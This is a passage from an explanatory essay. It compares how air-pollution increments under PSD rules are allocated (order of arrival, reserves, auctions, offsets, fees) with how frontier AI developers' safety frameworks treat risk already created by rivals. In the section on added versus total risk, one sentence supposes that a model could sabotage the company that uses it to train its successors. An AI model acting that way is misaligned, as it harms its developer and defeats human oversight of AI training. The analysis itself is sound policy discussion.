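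In Class I areas, by contrast, plants spread over a wide region can all add to pollution in the same park, so a new plant may affect the park even if it is built elsewhere in the region. A limit on each project's share does not solve this problem either. In North Dakota, the largest of the five plants in 1977 was expected to use 2.0 micrograms of an increment of 5. New York's short-term limit of three-quarters of the increment would have been 3.75 micrograms, so no plant would have exceeded it. The limit would have mattered only if the state had treated Basin Electric's two Antelope Valley units, at 4.0 micrograms together, as one project. A company can weaken a per-project limit by dividing its plans into several projects.

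Smith and Lorang's definition also covered a limit on what all plants together may use in a given period. Suppose North Dakota had reserved half of the park's increment, 2.5 micrograms, for companies that applied after 1977. Coal Creek and Coyote would have fitted within the other half, using 2.1 micrograms between them, but there would not have been enough left for ANG, which needed 1.6. The 1980 applicants would then have found 2.9 micrograms available instead of none. However, the state would have had to turn away a plant for which there was room, for the sake of companies that had not yet applied.

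Smith and Lorang expected strict BACT review to leave enough room for new plants in most areas for the foreseeable future. If it did not, officials could weigh the costs and benefits of accepting one plant instead of another. They also mentioned that some states were making room for growth by imposing stringent requirements on existing plants. A share limit puts the burden on the applicant instead.

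### Half the increment at a state border

EPA did use a fixed split in one situation, for two states in a dispute over increment. Under the same 1978 notice that acknowledged first-come, first-served, neither state may approve a source, or a series of sources, that would use more than half of the applicable increment at the border. For sulphur dioxide over 24 hours in Class II areas, half is 45.5 micrograms.

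Because the rule covers a series of sources, a state cannot avoid it by approving many small plants. The rule also protects a state that develops later, since its neighbour cannot take the whole increment at the border by issuing permits faster. Within each state's half, which companies get a share of the increment can still depend on who applies first.

Stensvaag writes that Oren, who has examined the rule at length, "is not a cheerleader for it", but does not give Oren's reasons. The rule has at least two weaknesses. It applies only when states are in a dispute, so if a state does not object in time, more than half of the increment may already be used. It also divides the increment equally, whatever each state needs. If one state has no plans to build near the border, half of the increment there could stay unused while companies on the other side pay for extra controls.

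EPA calculates the half from the increment in the state where the plant would be built. If one side of a border were in Class III and the other in Class II, half of the Class III increment would be 91 micrograms, as much as the whole Class II increment. This has not mattered because no state has created a Class III area.

### When a reserve is worth its cost

A reserve protects companies that could not have applied earlier. A company that does not exist yet does not have an equal chance to be first, and neither does a town whose industry arrives twenty years after its neighbour's. Smith and Lorang noted that some people consider first-come, first-served fair on the grounds that everybody has that chance.

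If no other company comes later, the early ones will have paid for extra controls or built smaller plants to save room that nobody uses. Local residents still get cleaner air, but a state that wants cleaner air for its own sake can require it directly.

Whether the cost is worthwhile depends partly on how expensive it would be to make room later. Suppose A can cut 4 micrograms for $4 million while it is building its plant, but would have to spend $12 million to make the same cut afterwards. C may arrive later and need those 4 micrograms, and its own cuts would cost $20 million. If the state keeps no reserve, C can pay A to make the late cut for $12 million. Ignoring the value of cleaner air, the reserve is worthwhile if:

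chance that a later company needs the room > cost of the cut now ÷ cost of making room later

Here the chance must be more than one in three. If A refuses to sell, perhaps because C is a competitor, C must spend $20 million on its own plant, and the chance need only be more than one in five. If A could make the cut later for the same $4 million, the state would do better to wait.

Smith and Lorang considered a similar argument about whether new plants should have to install controls instead of buying credits. They replied that the certain expense of denying companies the cheapest controls today would offset any saving from avoiding later retrofits. Their reply is too general, because a large enough difference in cost can justify installing controls early even when the need for them is uncertain.

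However, the chance that anyone will need the reserved room is often low. Oren found that increments rarely limit growth, which suggests that Smith and Lorang were right about most clean areas. Oren sees little merit in the Class II and Class III increments themselves, and reserving part of an increment that seldom limits growth protects very little. A reserve is easier to justify where the increment is small and many plants affect the same place, as at Theodore Roosevelt National Park.

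A state can also limit the drawback of a reserve by letting it expire. The Vermont Agency of Natural Resources does this with emission cuts that go beyond its standards. With the secretary's approval, a company can save such a cut to offset future growth, but only if it made the cut within the five years before the new application. A similar time limit on reserved increment would stop a state from holding room indefinitely for companies that never come, though a company that arrived after the limit would again have to take whatever earlier applicants had left.

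## The Repetto study: order of arrival compared with auctions, offsets and fees

A reserve limits how much of the increment early applicants can take, but they still pay nothing for their share, and companies still receive the unreserved part in the order they apply. Robert Repetto of Harvard University used a grant from EPA to examine whether other methods would work better. Smith and Lorang summarised his study in their 1981 draft report to Congress.

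Repetto compared four methods:

- Under order of arrival, each company may use whatever earlier applicants have left.
- In an auction, companies bid for shares of the increment.
- Under a partial offset rule, a newcomer must obtain cuts at existing plants, but the cuts can be smaller than the pollution it adds.
- Under an excess fee, a company may go over the limit if it pays for the excess.

Order of arrival and auctions both divide a fixed amount of allowed pollution. With partial offsets, the room for new plants depends on how much the owners of existing plants are willing to cut emissions. The fee is based on the assumption that above some cost of control, keeping to the limit is no longer worthwhile.

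### Three companies under each method

Companies A, B and C from the earlier example illustrate how the methods differ. The annual increment is 20 micrograms, and with BACT the three plants would add 9, 8 and 7 micrograms at the same point. Each could cut up to 4 micrograms more, at $1 million per microgram for A, $2 million for B and $5 million for C. Suppose an old power station nearby was running before the counting began. It uses no increment, and it could cut its contribution at that point by up to 12 micrograms, at $3 million per microgram.

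Under order of arrival, if C applies last and nobody trades, it has to cut 4 micrograms at a cost of $20 million, as before. Neither A nor the power station gains anything by polluting less.

Smith and Lorang describe a sealed-bid auction. The regulator fills the highest bids until the increment runs out, and every winner pays the price of the last bid filled. A will bid at most $1 million for each of the 4 micrograms it could avoid, since cutting them costs no more than that. B will bid up to $2 million for each of its 4, and C up to $5 million. All three bid much more for the micrograms they cannot avoid. A therefore loses the bidding for its 4 avoidable micrograms and cuts them instead. The last bid filled is B's, so the companies pay $2 million for each of the 20 micrograms, or $40 million in all.

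Now suppose a partial offset rule requires half a microgram of cuts for every microgram added. If the power station sells its cuts at cost, a newcomer pays $1.5 million for each microgram it adds. A can avoid a microgram for $1 million, so it cuts 4 and adds only 5. For B and C, offsets are cheaper than their own cuts, so they add 8 and 7. Together the three add 20 micrograms and pay the power station $30 million to cut 10.

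With an excess fee of $3 million per microgram, A and B apply first and pay nothing. C goes over the limit by 4 micrograms and pays $12 million, which is less than the $20 million it would spend on cuts. If the fee were $6 million, C would make the cuts instead. Under the emission fee that EPA listed in 1978, by contrast, every plant would have paid for everything it emitted.

| Method | Who cuts, in micrograms | Rise in pollution | Cost of the cuts | Total bill for A, B and C |
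|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | C cuts 4 | 20 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Auction | A cuts 4 | 20 | $4 million | $44 million |
| Partial offsets at one half | A cuts 4, the power station 10 | 10 | $34 million | $34 million |
| Excess fee of $3 million | Nobody | 24 | None | $12 million |

The auction meets the limit at the lowest real cost, but companies pay the most under it because most of their payment goes to the government. Smith and Lorang expected industry to dislike auctions for this reason. Partial offsets have a higher real cost than the auction, but pollution rises by only half as much.

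The methods also change how much a company gains by applying early. If the regulator holds the auction on a fixed date, the company gains nothing. Under partial offsets every newcomer pays, whatever its place in the queue, though an early one may be able to buy the cheapest cuts before they run out. The $3 million fee keeps the queue, but being last would cost C $12 million instead of $20 million, so C would spend less to avoid it.

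### What Repetto found

Repetto worked through hypothetical markets rather than studying particular pollutants or industries. He used four levels of demand, four of supply, two offset ratios, two fee levels and three degrees of competition, which makes 192 combinations. Applying the four methods to each would give the 768 numerical cases that Smith and Lorang report. Repetto assessed each case on nine criteria.

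Of the methods compared, first-come, first-served allocation contributed least to efficient pollution control. When a new plant enters an area, neither it nor the existing plants have any incentive to meet the air quality target at the lowest cost. Smith and Lorang add that a rival that values the first company's share of the increment more highly cannot buy it until that company has built its plant, because only then can the company sell its share as an existing source.

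None of the alternatives was best everywhere. Under a wide range of conditions, partial offsets tended to produce the strongest incentive to cut pollution, the highest payments to existing plants and the smallest net increase in emissions. Repetto could not otherwise rank the methods across the nine criteria, so he concluded that the most cost-effective choice would depend on local conditions. He made two generalisations:

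- An auction is most likely to do well where expected growth is large compared with existing emissions, and where BACT at new plants does not cost much more than the usual controls at existing ones.
- Some form of offset market might do better where existing emissions are large compared with expected growth.

The example suggests that an auction needs several newcomers, because it can only move emission cuts from one newcomer to another. It misses few savings if old plants cannot make cuts more cheaply than newcomers. Offsets can move cuts to old plants, so they are more useful where there are many such plants.

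Repetto chose the levels of demand, supply and competition in his cases, so a method that does well in most of them may not do well in most real places. This makes the study less conclusive than the number of cases suggests. The finding about order of arrival is more reliable because it follows from how the rule works. A company that gets its share free and cannot easily sell what it does not use has little reason to use less.

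Repetto also questioned fixed limits themselves. He argued that in most clean areas, the harm from pollution probably rises in proportion to emissions, while the cost of further cuts rises steeply. A fixed limit can then force companies to make very expensive cuts for little benefit, which a fee would avoid. He made an exception for pristine areas valued for their scenery, where a little pollution can do great damage and further emissions add little more. There he favoured controls strict enough to make companies build elsewhere.

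If he is right about scenery, the first plant near a national park does most of the harm and the fifth does very little. Yet allocation by order of arrival lets the first plant in freely and makes the fifth prove that it is harmless. The argument does not cover every kind of damage, though. Lichens, for example, may survive the first plant's sulphur dioxide but die from the fifth's.

### Too few bidders, too many measuring points

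An auction needs competing bidders, and Repetto's evidence suggested there would seldom be any. In a given year, usually only one major new source would want to use part of the increment in an air quality region. Even two new sources in the same region might not compete, because their pollution could affect different places.

If A is the only bidder this year, it gets its 9 micrograms for nothing or for the regulator's minimum price. B does the same next year, which leaves 3 micrograms for C. An auction with one bidder at a time is therefore much like order of arrival. Smith and Lorang suggested letting companies bid for room they would use later and defer some of the payment. That would help if C already knew it wanted a plant, but not if C had no project yet.

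A small auction is also easy to manipulate. The last bid filled sets the price for everyone, so a company that expects to make that bid can gain by bidding less than a share is worth to it. Smith and Lorang thought the pricing rule would prevent such low bids. In the example, B's bid sets the price. If B guesses that A will stop at $1 million, it can bid $1.1 million for its last 4 micrograms instead of $2 million and still win them. The price then falls to $1.1 million, and B saves $7.2 million on its 8 micrograms. To keep out a competitor, a company might also buy more than it needs. Smith and Lorang proposed limiting the percentage that any one bidder could buy, much as New York limited each project's share.

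A bidder would also need enough room at every point where its plant had a relevant effect, and a plant raises pollution at many points, by a different amount at each. Suppose C needs 7 micrograms in a valley, 3 on a ridge and 1 at the edge of a town. If it wins the valley and the ridge but loses the town, it has paid for rights it cannot use. EPA's analysts concluded that this would make auctions for pollutants with local effects complicated to run. The problem would be smaller if companies could buy the missing rights from one another afterwards, or sell an incomplete set, but a market for the missing rights would have few traders too.

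Offsets also need sellers, and most regions had few large plants that could sell cuts. If the old power station in the example is the only one, it can charge well above the $3 million that a cut costs it. Smith and Lorang noted that partial offsets help only where offsets are available, and in such places a latecomer that values the room highly can already buy it from an existing plant. Even under order of arrival, C could pay the power station $12 million for 4 micrograms instead of spending $20 million on its own plant. A partial offset rule also makes newcomers pay while plenty of increment is left, which keeps the air cleaner but adds a cost for companies that arrive early.

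EPA already had experience with offsets in areas that failed the national standards, where new plants had to obtain them. By August 1979, states had approved about 500 permits for new sources under these policies. In about 95 percent of the cases, the company made the cuts at its own plants. In about 15 cases someone else made the cuts, and in all but two or three of those the company got them free. Sometimes a state agency had encouraged the donation or arranged the cuts itself.

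In January 1979 EPA began allowing companies to save pollution cuts for later use or sale, a practice it called banking. Mendrick (1982), in *Regulating with a Carrot*, found that few banks had opened and that trading was not active enough to raise prices to where they would encourage companies to cut pollution. Mendrick blamed how governments had set up the policy and thought better rules could produce active markets. That may be true in large industrial cities, but it is less likely in clean rural areas, where companies have fewer plants to trade with.

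EPA's internal analysis found that an auction would probably bring only small gains over other workable methods in most cases. Those methods included strict BACT review and tighter requirements on existing plants, so the finding does not show that order of arrival was nearly as good as an auction. Smith and Lorang described the analysis as still limited, and EPA had not fully explored how far resale could solve the problems with auctions.

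In 1980 EPA was still considering marketable permits and emission fees for PSD rules on five more pollutants, including nitrogen oxides and lead, according to the conference paper *Prevention of significant deterioration Set II. a regulatory analysis*. For nitrogen dioxide it eventually chose an increment like the others.

### How often the increment runs short

The choice of method matters only if companies want more of the increment than is available. Smith and Lorang expected the increment to exceed total demand in most areas and for most pollutants. They forecast that shortages would be rare for particles. For sulphur dioxide, they expected a problem in the near term but forecast that shortages would be rare by 2000.

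The near-term forecast fits North Dakota, where five plants had already used up a national park's sulphur dioxide increment. Oren later found that increments have seldom held back growth, which fits the long-term forecast. There seems to be no national count of how often an increment has forced a company to change or abandon a project.

The Bay Area Air Quality Management District has to review its increments every year. Its *PSD Increment Consumption Status Report* (2008) lists four applications that had required an increment analysis, for nitrogen dioxide and PM10. Use of both increments was still below the Class II limits. Four applications is few for a region that includes San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, but the count would miss any company that kept its plant small enough to avoid the analysis. One urban district is also a poor guide to places where several companies want to build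 beside the same coalfield.

The forecast also predates EPA's increments for nitrogen dioxide and PM2.5, so it does not cover the pollutants to watch if data-centre developers do compete for increment.

### Evidence from rules that exempt old plants

No published study seems to measure how much more late PSD applicants pay than early ones. Economists have studied a related advantage that existing plants have over new ones. New Source Review, the set of federal rules that includes PSD, requires expensive controls at new plants but exempts plants that already existed. In the example, A, B and C would all count as new, and only the power station would be exempt.

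The studies are still relevant because the incentive is similar. If entering the market is expensive, a company already in it has a reason to keep its old plant running.

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 privately owned electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They used differences in local regulation to estimate how the rules affected the age of the utilities' equipment, and how that age affected sulphur dioxide emissions. Regulation slowed the replacement of old equipment and raised its average age by 3.29 years, or 24.6 percent, which implies an increase from about 13 years to nearly 17. The extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. They also estimated that without regulation, emissions per unit of electricity would have been about 35 percent higher.

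An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification. In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) examined what happened when the government began to enforce this condition more strictly. In November 1999 the government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, seeking to make them install new controls or close the plants, and pay up to $27,500 a day for each violation. As the two economists explain in a preliminary draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), they used coal plants that already had scrubbers as a control group for those that didn't. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases, are the most expensive of the required controls, so plants that already had them had little to lose from stricter enforcement.

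Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants. They found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

A dispute over a Detroit Edison plant shows how this could happen. In 2000 the company wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made the plant more efficient and reliable. An EPA official ruled this a major modification. The company eventually agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level to avoid the requirements for new plants. A plant that already holds a share of the increment can face a similar choice, since a large modification needs a new PSD permit and any extra pollution has to fit within the remaining increment.

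The largest estimates come from *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which compared coal boilers that were exempt from New Source Review with boilers that were not. The exemption was valuable because a new boiler in effect needed a scrubber. *Still your grandfather’s boiler*, an earlier working paper by the team (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), cites EPA figures that put the cost of installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million. State rules could also affect how long a boiler lasted, so the team accounted for them with a dataset it assembled of state sulphur dioxide rules going back to 1970. It also used the variation in federal rules by boiler size and purpose.

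The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a drop from roughly 4 percent to 1.6 percent. At those rates, about 72 percent of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with about 44 percent of other boilers. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 version's figure was as high as $65 billion for 1998, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers lasted longer.

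Congress had expected the advantage to fade as old plants closed, typically after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. This may also explain why Nelson and colleagues found a smaller problem, since their data end in 1983, when many of the exempt plants were not yet due to retire.

These results probably overstate how much the increments favor incumbents. A new coal boiler needed a scrubber almost anywhere in the country, whereas a late PSD applicant faces extra costs only where the increment is scarce. Early PSD plants also had to meet BACT, so they were cleaner than the exempt boilers. But the studies show that a cost imposed only on newcomers can keep incumbents in business for decades, much longer than the people who wrote the rule expected.

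### The case for order of arrival

Order of arrival is easy to administer. The regulator has to work out how much room is left, as it would under any method that keeps to the limit, but it does not have to compare the merits of projects or know what each company's cuts would cost. Smith and Lorang pointed out that an agency that allocates shares at its own discretion needs such information, and that its decisions will reflect any errors or bias in the data.

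The rule is also familiar and easy to understand. Some people consider it fair because the companies that want the room most will make the effort to be first. This argument is weak because being first also depends on having money and a project that is ready, so the first company may want the room no more than its rivals do.

A stronger argument is that a power plant takes years to pay for itself, and lenders will be reluctant to finance one if the state may later give its share of the increment to somebody else. Bialek and colleagues accept that treating old and new plants differently reduces uncertainty for investors and can sometimes be justified as fair or efficient. Bushnell and Wolfram add that refitting an existing plant can be prohibitively expensive, and that exempting existing owners gives them less reason to oppose a new rule. A government may therefore find it easier to introduce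 a limit if existing companies can keep their shares.

Order of arrival would also do less harm if companies could trade freely, because the cheapest pollution cuts would then happen regardless of who had applied first. Smith and Lorang made this point about allocation in general, arguing that with good trading, it matters less who gets the shares at first than that every share has an owner. But increments were hard to trade, so this defence doesn't apply to the system that existed.

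The rule is more expensive and less predictable for latecomers. C cannot know years ahead how much room A and B will leave. Once an increment is full, arguments over variances and new calculations can cost far more than the original allocation did, as happened in North Dakota.

Protecting investment also doesn't require giving shares away to whoever applies first, because a company that bought its share at auction could hold it just as securely. Congress protected existing owners in another way when it created the federal cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990. Bialek and colleagues explain that many existing plants received free allowances based on how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, and that their owners went on receiving them even after a plant had closed. This benefited incumbents but gave nobody a reason to keep an old boiler running. Under PSD, by contrast, when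 a company closes a plant without arranging an offset, the room the plant used goes to the next applicant.

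## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat risk already created by rivals

An increment limits the total pollution that all the plants in an area may add. AI developers face no comparable limit on their combined risk. *Frontier developers* are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each of the three has published a *safety framework*, which sets out the catastrophic risks the company looks for, the model abilities that call for stronger safeguards, and who decides whether to go ahead. Some frameworks also include clauses on what the company may do once a rival has created a similar risk. An early plant leaves less of the increment for later plants, but under these clauses a rival's early release can loosen the rules for later developers.

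### Thresholds for each model, but no shared limit

No law, agreement or framework in force in December 2026 seems to cap the total catastrophic risk from all developers, so a shared AI risk allowance is still hypothetical. Existing rules are closer to BACT, a standard that each new plant must meet however many others there are.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI checks each model against two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI first designated a model, Astra, as Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold depends on what the model can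 do, regardless of how many other companies have such a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a risk total. Anthropic writes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and it recommends measures to keep catastrophic risk low across the industry. But it recommends that each developer make a strong argument about its own systems. Anthropic gives no figure for the acceptable total and no method for dividing it among developers, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't.

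The laws also regulate each company separately. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets such duties. It relies on legal thresholds for training compute, which determine which models a law covers but do not set how much risk those models may create together.

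A voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House is looser still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

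The nearest thing to a shared limit is a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. The company called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards work before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It did suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

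Anthropic's chief executive also published a proposal that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlined legislation with five elements, including a "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.

Both proposals would bind every developer, but they limit how capable AI becomes and how fast it improves rather than the total risk. Ten companies could each build a system just below OpenAI's threshold without anyone having to add up the risk from all ten.

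### What a rival's release allows

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- conclude that the change would not add significantly to the total danger of severe harm
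- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

OpenAI did not say which requirements it might loosen or by how much. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026. It still referred to the April 2025 version when it assessed Astra in September 2026.

The fourth condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it also lets the least careful company determine how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards. If every developer adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the worst developer's and truthfully report that it was still more protective.

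Until February 2026 Anthropic had committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Its current policy also allows for a *marginal risk analysis*, an argument that Anthropic's systems look less risky once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The clause applies when Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead. It must then describe:

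- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the decision on their own unless the argument plays a major role. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve it too.

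This clause doesn't change any particular safeguard. It lets Anthropic proceed in a situation the company considers dangerous overall, provided it explains why. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk that others have already created. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summed up the reasoning as "you should see the other guy".

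An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to being stricter in some situations. The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard doesn't depend on a model crossing that threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
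| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one. A single careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. Even a rival that starts behind Anthropic ends the first commitment if it catches up.

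The commitments to delay may soon matter. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, or for Anthropic to expect it to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. But both commitments to delay depend on whether a particular model meets the threshold, and Anthropic does not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does. It is therefore unclear whether either commitment is active yet.

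Google DeepMind's version is the vaguest. In the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it named no triggering event or conditions.

### Comparisons that leave out dangerous rivals

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets a developer compare its model with an existing one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

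Under the Code, a developer can skip some testing of a new model by comparing it with an existing one, but the conditions are demanding. The new model must not bring materially different dangers or do better on relevant tests of dangerous ability. The existing model must generally have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, so a dangerous rival model would not qualify. The developer must also know the existing model's design, abilities and safeguards well. A company can rarely see that much of a competitor's closed model, so it will mostly use its own earlier models for comparison. An earlier release gives developers no reason under the Code to accept a higher level of risk.

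California drew a similar line in SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore show that its model adds nothing by citing a library book, but not by citing a rival's chatbot.

### Added risk and total risk

A company that judges *added risk* compares the world after its release with the world without it. A company that judges *total risk* considers the combined risk from all developers after the release. An earlier release by another developer lowers the added risk but raises the total risk.

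In an invented example, companies Alpha and Beta each have a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Either model alone would create a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year. Many attackers could use one as easily as the other, so the two together create a risk of 4 in 10,000 rather than the sum of 6. The table shows what happens to Beta under two possible rules. One allows each release to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and the other limits the total risk from all developers to 3 in 10,000.

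| | Beta releases first | Beta releases after Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Beta adds | 3 | 1 |
| Total risk afterwards | 3 | 4 |
| Limit of 1 on added risk | Fails | Passes |
| Limit of 3 on total risk | Passes | Fails |

Beta's model is the same in both columns. Once Alpha has released its model, the first rule lets Beta release its own without further safeguards, while the second requires Beta to improve its safeguards or wait.

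Under the total limit, Beta has a reason to hurry, as applicants do when an increment is scarce. Under the limit on added risk, it would rather let Alpha go first, though it may still hurry for commercial reasons. But Alpha could not have released its model as it stands under the limit on added risk either, because the model would have added 3. Beta therefore benefits only if Alpha ignored the rule, released before it existed, or released from a country without one. OpenAI's clause covers the same kind of case, in which a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

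The PSD baseline stays fixed, so pollution from every later plant counts against the increment. But when an AI developer judges only the risk its release adds, that release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and added risk is then measured from a higher level.

How much an earlier release helps Beta depends on whether the two models would cause the same harm. The overlap is large if the danger is that someone uses a model to design a weapon, because one model may be enough. It is small if the danger is that a model sabotages the company that uses it to train its successors, because Alpha's untrustworthy model does not make Beta's any safer. If both models could do this kind of harm independently, Beta would add 3 and fail the limit on added risk whether it came first or second. A rival's release is therefore a much better argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse than for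 relaxing controls on a company's own models. OpenAI's third condition would account for this difference if the company assessed each kind of harm separately.

### Why developers want these clauses

Anthropic explains its clause as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic wrote in the same policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

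In support of its November proposal, OpenAI made the related argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. Amodei adds that a leading company can push others to adopt better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

Companies also have a practical reason to consider what rivals' models already make possible. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's model, a strict safeguard on a second model may prevent very little harm while turning away legitimate users. This argument is correct, though incomplete.

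GovAI, a research group on AI governance, cautiously sides with Anthropic in its review *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's clause had drawn criticism the year before, when Fortune (2025) asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

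### How small additions become a large risk

The main difficulty with judging each developer by the risk it adds is that these additions may not sum to the total. After both releases in the example, the risk is 4, and it would fall to 0 if both developers withdrew their models. If only Alpha withdrew its model, the risk would fall to 3, so Alpha can correctly say that it is responsible for only 1. Beta can say the same. Together, their claims account for only half of the total, and neither developer has a reason to deal with the rest.

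The Interior Department's 1982 argument for the later North Dakota plants, that they would add only a little to existing pollution, had the same weakness.

The additions can also build up. Suppose five more companies follow Beta and each adds 1. Every release stays within the limit on added risk, but the total rises from 4 to 9, three times the total limit. Plants that each stay below a significant impact level can use up an increment in much the same way, but PSD regulators count their emissions later. No regulator keeps a similar count for AI. Anthropic's policy requires the company to compare itself with competitors, but not to add up their risks.

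A developer can answer that withholding its own model would not have stopped the other five. That is a good answer if the other models can no longer be withdrawn, as when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. It is weaker for closed models, which their owners can still restrict or withdraw. Anthropic's definition refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, so which risks it covers depends heavily on how strictly the company reads that word. If Alpha treats the risk from Beta's closed model as unavoidable and Beta does the same with Alpha's, each keeps its own model available because the other's is available.

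Recent events give some reason to think that a company can sometimes act alone. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards, eWeek reports. In November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither company made its delay depend on a rival doing the same. But a delay of a few weeks sets a company back far less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic's argument is about, and a company that can accept a short delay may still be unwilling to risk an open-ended pause.

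## A shared AI risk allowance filled in order of arrival: a worked example

Researchers have proposed numerical limits on catastrophic risk from AI, but nobody seems to have proposed a fixed total that developers would use up in the order they arrive. The shared allowance, developers and risk figures in this example are all hypothetical.

### Risk limits and risk budgets

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that humanity faces a 1 in 6 *existential risk* this century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The idea of a risk budget for humanity comes from adding up such risks over time. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord agreed that humanity might accept a 1 percent risk for one year but would then have to reduce it to survive in the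 long term. At 1 percent every year, the chance of lasting a century is about 37 percent. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each year, the total never reaches 2 percent. Such a budget covers every source of existential risk, so AI developers could claim only part of it.

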